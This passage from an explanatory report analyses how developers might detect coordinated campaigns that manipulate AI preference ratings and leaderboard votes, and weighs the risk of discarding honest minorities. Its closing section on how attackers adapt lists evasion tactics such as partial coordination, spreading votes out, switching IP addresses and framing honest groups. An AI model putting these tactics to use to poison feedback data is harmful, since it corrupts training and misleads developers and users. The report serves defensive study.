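The cut-off rises by slightly more than 2 with each vote, so to be flagged, a user has to keep making choices that fewer than about 37% of earlier visitors made. Suppose an attacker's votes are all coded 1. If the target normally wins 20% of its battles, each vote adds 3.22, and the total passes the cut-off after 15 votes. At 60%, each vote adds only 1.02, and the attacker never triggers the test. Votes coded 0 always get a $p$ of 1 and add nothing.

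LMSYS tried the test on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" sent 100 times, and on 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes each. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the abnormal users and one ordinary user. LMSYS cited a true-positive rate of 90%, but that figure matches the share of flagged users who were abnormal (13 of 14). The test missed the other 12 abnormal users, most of whom behaved abnormally only some of the time.

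Half the users in this trial were abnormal, which made the flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. Among 10,000 active users of whom 100 were abnormal, a test with the same error rates would flag 52 abnormal users and 396 ordinary ones. Most users would also have cast too few votes to test, since Arena had received an average of only 2.7 votes per user. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing AI answers to questions about scientific literature, uses the same test.

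*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes calculating how probable an account's whole voting record would be for an ordinary user. A program then flags the account if fewer than 1% of simulated ordinary users have a record at least as improbable. This test detected simulated attackers who supported their target and voted at random in other battles. It detected them by their random votes, because always voting for a popular model isn't improbable.

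Suppose ordinary users choose the stronger model 75% of the time. Over 50 votes, only 0.6% of ordinary users would choose the weaker model at least 21 times, but 90% of random voters would. An attacker who votes according to the public ranking in those battles avoids detection by this test.

The slightly false scores that Huang and colleagues considered publishing would expose such copying, but only over many votes. Suppose ordinary users split evenly between two models. If the false scores led an attacker to choose one of them 60% of the time, it would take about 230 votes, on average, for the attacker's voting record to become 100 times more probable for a copier than for an ordinary user. At 70%, it would take about 56.

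Other tests use the direction of the votes. Fleisig and colleagues suggest flagging voters whose choices always improve one model's position, because honest votes should have mixed effects. If each honest vote were equally likely to help or hurt a model, the chance of 20 helpful votes in a row would be about one in a million. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other users' rankings, since people who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better.

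Both ideas work only if each person casts many votes. The 1.67 million votes that Huang and colleagues used came from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each. In their simulation, 696 votes moved a model from second place to first. At the average rate, about 200 accounts could cast that many votes without any account having an unusual number.

### Planted questions

A developer can mix in questions with known answers and remove raters who get too many wrong. This works well against careless raters. If honest raters answer 90% of these questions correctly, removing anyone who gets at least six of 20 wrong would remove 98% of people who click at random and about 1% of honest raters.

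It would remove only 3.5% of campaigners who lied on one of the 20 questions and did honest work on the rest. To catch them, the developer would have to guess the campaign's subject and plant many questions on it. A contested political subject may also have no answer that the developer can fairly call correct. An AI agent can pass simple attention checks too, as Westwood's experiment with online surveys showed.

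Hostile users were a problem for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. Meta's researchers found that judging a user across many messages generally worked better than judging each message separately. That approach works better against trolls, who misbehave repeatedly, than against a campaigner who misreports once and then leaves.

### Unusual agreement between two raters

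Members of a coalition may each look ordinary but agree with one another unusually often. Suppose that among a developer's 10,000 raters, ordinary pairs agree on 65% of the items they have both rated, and coordinated pairs agree on 95%.

For a single pair of raters, 21 shared items would be enough to test for coordination. Two ordinary raters would agree on at least 19 of them about 0.9% of the time, while a coordinated pair would do so 92% of the time. But 10,000 raters form 49,995,000 pairs. If every pair had 21 shared items, flagging those that agreed on at least 19 would wrongly flag about 430,000 pairs.

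To keep the chance of even one false flag below 5%, the developer can divide 5% by the number of pairs, which gives a limit of one in a billion for each. With 92 shared items and a requirement of at least 85 agreements, the chance of flagging an ordinary pair is

$$\sum_{i=85}^{92}\binom{92}{i}\,0.65^{i}\,0.35^{92-i}\approx 8.3\times10^{-10}$$

This is just under the limit, and the rule would still find 91% of coordinated pairs. With fewer than 92 shared items, no cut-off can stay within the limit and find at least 90% of coordinated pairs.

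| Shared items | Agreements required | Coordinated pairs found | Ordinary pairs wrongly flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 19 | 92% | About 430,000 |
| 49 | 49 | 8% | 0.03 |
| 92 | 85 | 91% | 0.04 |

Most preference datasets don't contain 92 shared items per pair. If $c$ randomly chosen raters judge each of $N$ items, and there are $R$ raters in total, the average pair shares

$$\frac{N\,c\,(c-1)}{R\,(R-1)}$$

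items. With 10,000 raters and three judgements per item, the developer would need about 1.5 billion items for the average pair to share 92. If only one person judges each item, no pair shares anything.

The method is more realistic for a small paid workforce. LMSYS lists 338,704 conversations from 143 people in one of Anthropic's datasets. If three of those people had judged each conversation, any two of them would have judged about 100 of the same conversations on average. But Arena users cast an average of 2.7 votes each, so at most 3% of them could have cast 92 or more. Arena users also wrote their own prompts, so two users would rarely have judged the same answers.

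A developer can get around the shortage by comparing votes on similar items. For example, a program could count how often each rater prefers the answer that praises a certain company. If honest raters have no preference, a rater who chooses that answer every time would stand out after only 28 such votes, even after the developer corrects for testing 10,000 raters on 1,000 subjects. But a rater who sincerely likes the company may also choose that answer every time.

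The pair test has the same weakness because it assumes that all honest pairs agree equally often. Suppose 1,000 of the raters share a political outlook and agree with one another 80% of the time. With 92 shared items, the strict rule would wrongly flag about 470 pairs among them.

### Shared timing and shared targets

People who follow the same instructions often act on the same things at about the same time. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) used this pattern to find groups of Facebook users who had given Pages fraudulent likes. It needs only a record of who liked which Page and when, so nobody has to judge whether a Page deserved the like.

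Timing can provide strong evidence from very few items. Suppose honest raters are equally likely to rate an item in any of the 720 hours of a month. Two raters who rated the same three items would have about a one in 373 million chance of matching to the hour on all three. Among 50 million such pairs, a developer would expect 0.13 accidental matches. Real raters aren't spread so evenly because many people try a new model on its launch day. A developer therefore has to compare suspicious pairs with other pairs who were active on the same days.

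Shared targets are also evidence of coordination, especially when few other people rated them. For example, two people who rated the same 12 obscure answers may be following a list. Sharing a popular target, such as a famous model, is weaker evidence because many unconnected people rate it. FRAUDAR, a fraud-detection method from 2016, therefore gives less weight to popular targets, which means attackers gain less by also rating popular items to look ordinary.

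X looks for similar patterns in Community Notes. Selvam and colleagues explain that its correlated-rater detection examines which people rate the same notes. X may discard suspicious ratings or recalculate scores without them to find notes whose scores change a lot. It also requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side of its main political divide, but this does little to stop an attacker who already has accounts on both sides.

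X has since added checks for coordination between people who write notes and people who rate them. Social Media Today quotes X as saying that when its program finds anomalous correlations, the ratings no longer help a note reach Helpful status. The outlet says this treats the coordinated ratings as if they all came from one user.

Such checks make it harder to reuse accounts. If the same ten accounts promote 20 notes, every pair shares all 20 targets. If the attacker draws ten accounts at random from a pool of 100 for each note, the average pair shares only 0.18 targets. This makes the pattern much harder to find, but the attacker has to maintain ten times as many accounts. Selvam and colleagues estimated that each phone number costs three dollars a month, so the monthly cost rises from 30 to 300 dollars.

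### Evidence from the trained model

A developer can also use an influence estimate to predict how the model would differ without certain ratings, and this doesn't require retraining. The estimate divides a rating's gradient by the curvature of the loss on the rest of the data, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the model's parameters move away from their trained values.

In the earlier vote of 60 for A and 65 for B, a coalition cast 25 of the votes for B, and A's fitted lead was −0.08. Each vote for B contributes a gradient of size 0.48 that lowers A's lead, and the total curvature of the loss is $125\times0.48\times0.52$, or 31.2. Dividing the gradient by the curvature predicts that removing one vote for B should raise A's lead by about 0.015, and removing all 25 should raise it by 0.38, to 0.30. The actual lead without the coalition is 0.41. The estimate is too low because the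 method assumes small changes, and removing 25 of 125 votes is a large one.

For a neural network with billions of parameters, a developer can only approximate the resistance. Retraining without the suspects' ratings is more reliable but takes far more computation, especially with DPO, where the developer has to retrain the language model itself. The developer should also retrain after removing an equal number of randomly chosen raters who worked on the same subject. Otherwise, the loss of data could explain any difference between the original and retrained models.

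A group's influence on the model is not evidence that its members coordinated. In the 60–65 vote, removing any 25 people who chose B would give A the same lead, whether or not they belonged to the coalition. These methods are most useful for deciding which suspected groups to investigate, since a group with no measurable effect on the model may not be worth investigating.

Another approach is to compare the raters with a trusted panel. Suppose 48% of a large pool of raters choose response A, but 60% of trusted people would. A panel would need to cast about 180 votes to have a 90% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The experts whom LMSYS recruited to check Arena votes spent three to five minutes on each comparison, so 180 comparisons would take about 12 hours. That is feasible for one subject, but a thousand subjects would take about 12,000 hours.

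Honest crowds also differ from experts. In the LMSYS check of 160 battles, Arena users agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger model in each battle, had a win rate 6 to 13 percentage points lower among users than among experts. LMSYS attributed most of the extra disagreement to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The 12-point gap in the example could therefore arise without a campaign.

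### When an honest minority looks like a campaign

The main objection to all these tests is that an honest minority's labels can match a coalition's exactly. More labels and better statistics can't solve this, because labels don't show how people came to vote as they did.

Removing an honest minority can reverse a decision. Suppose 10,000 people vote on whether a chatbot should avoid a certain phrase. Of these, 1,000 belong to a group that hears the phrase as an insult, and all of them vote to avoid it. The other 9,000 vote 4,800 to 4,200 against avoiding it, so the total is 5,200 to 4,800 in favour. A detection program would detect 1,000 people who agree perfectly, and if the developer removed them, the vote would be 4,800 to 4,200 against avoiding the phrase.

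Honest raters' labels may also be correlated because of the raters' circumstances. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that paid annotators usually work inside managed production systems, and argues that working conditions could systematically distort their labels. Colleagues who share a shift, deadline and supervisor might therefore skew their labels in the same direction without coordinating. They would also label the same targets at similar times, because their employer assigned both.

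The damage doesn't reveal intent either, since ordinary polarisation can block helpful notes just as deliberate suppression can, as Truong and colleagues found.

Evidence from outside the votes can sometimes help reveal coordination. Examples include the false names and reported payments at the 2024 Hugo Awards and the identically worded notes on British Conservatives' posts. Such evidence depends on organisers being careless or someone informing on them, and a developer who keeps only anonymous comparisons can't connect it to particular labels.

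A developer with no such evidence can, without accusing anyone, collect new ratings from randomly chosen people. These would show whether the group's view is common or its members were over-represented on that subject. If the new ratings match the group's, the developer has avoided removing honest people. If they don't, the developer still has to decide how much weight to give a sincere minority.

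### When a bloc is illegitimate

That decision depends on why the developer asks people for ratings. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, called extension, evidence and authority.

When annotators serve as an extension of the developer, they apply its standards to cases it has no time to judge. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A bloc of annotators that departs from the developer's standards is doing the job badly, even if its members are sincere, and the developer may overrule or remove them. Planted questions are a suitable test of annotators in this role because the developer's answer is correct by definition.

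If ratings are treated as evidence, annotators help the developer find something out. When the question is factual, the value of having many raters comes from their independence. If 25 people are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 85% of the time, but if they all copy one member, they are right only 60% of the time. It then makes sense to count a coordinated group as roughly one person, even if everyone in it is honest. But disagreement alone is a poor reason to discount people. Coyne notes that people affected by a decision may notice harms that outsiders miss.

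If the developer instead wants evidence about what the public prefers, a minority should count in proportion to its real size. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the public but 20% of the raters. Giving each member about a fifth of the weight of other raters would correct the imbalance, while removing the group would leave it unrepresented. Planted questions and checks for agreement are unsuitable here because raters are expected to disagree.

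On the authority view, raters have some right to decide how the model behaves, like members of a small legislature. Coyne argues that they can have this right only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer consents. Members of a legislature often agree on how to vote, so by this analogy an agreement among properly selected raters isn't cheating. Sybil accounts and mass recruitment are illegitimate because they change who the raters are. Even without coordination, raters on an open website where anyone may vote have no strong claim to represent the public.

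Coyne found that instructions often leave annotators' role unclear, which makes it hard to say afterwards that a bloc broke the rules. Developers may also be tempted to mix the roles. A developer could announce that the public decides how a model behaves, then remove people who disagree with the company. This would appear to shift responsibility to the public while leaving the developer in control. Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and choosing a role for each. A developer might then discount a bloc's votes on factual accuracy but count its votes on tone.

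### The effects of removing raters

Even a filter that ignores raters' opinions can change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm reversed. The remaining group was stricter, because the more consistent half of the raters scored content as 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. The researchers left open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

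A developer would have struggled to predict this effect. Demographic, ideological and psychological differences explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so a filtered group could look as representative as the original and still give different answers.

Inconsistency was also too common to be a sign of bad faith. In one dataset, the typical rater gave clearly different scores to more than half of the near-identical exchanges they saw. One person rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions.

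Campaigners who follow an agreed rule would be unusually consistent, so this filter would tend to keep them. If 10 of 100 raters belong to a coalition and the developer removes the 30 least consistent raters, none of them members, the coalition's share rises to 14%. A developer should therefore check how a filter changes the results on each subject before relying on it, and keep the removed ratings in case the filter was wrong.

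### How attackers adapt

A coalition can hide its agreement by rating honestly most of the time. Ordinary pairs of raters agree on 65% of items, and pairs who coordinate on every item they share agree on 95%. If coalition members coordinate on only a fifth of their shared items, their agreement falls to 71%. Finding 90% of such pairs among 10,000 raters would take about 3,300 shared items per pair, compared with 92 under full coordination. Members could lower their agreement further by deliberately disagreeing about subjects that don't matter to them.

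Coordinated raters can also spread their votes over weeks. Some sellers of fake Facebook likes already do this, and they also have their accounts like popular Pages, which makes the accounts resemble those of regular users. Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker can also switch IP addresses to defeat a test that treats each address as a person. Login requirements and rate limits make this harder, but recruits with real accounts can easily comply with them.

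Publishing the detection rules helps attackers test their methods in advance, as they can with X's public code and ratings. Secrecy would make such testing harder, but honest raters could not then find out why their votes had stopped counting. An attacker could also copy the votes of an honest group so that the group appears to be part of a campaign and loses its influence.

Some campaigns choose prompts that favour one model and then vote honestly, so a platform can't detect them by looking for false votes. It could look for a sudden cluster of prompts in one language. But in simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, attackers who chose prompts by broader traits, such as creativity or mathematics, still raised models by up to 14 places. These prompts would be harder to spot because ordinary users ask many similar questions.
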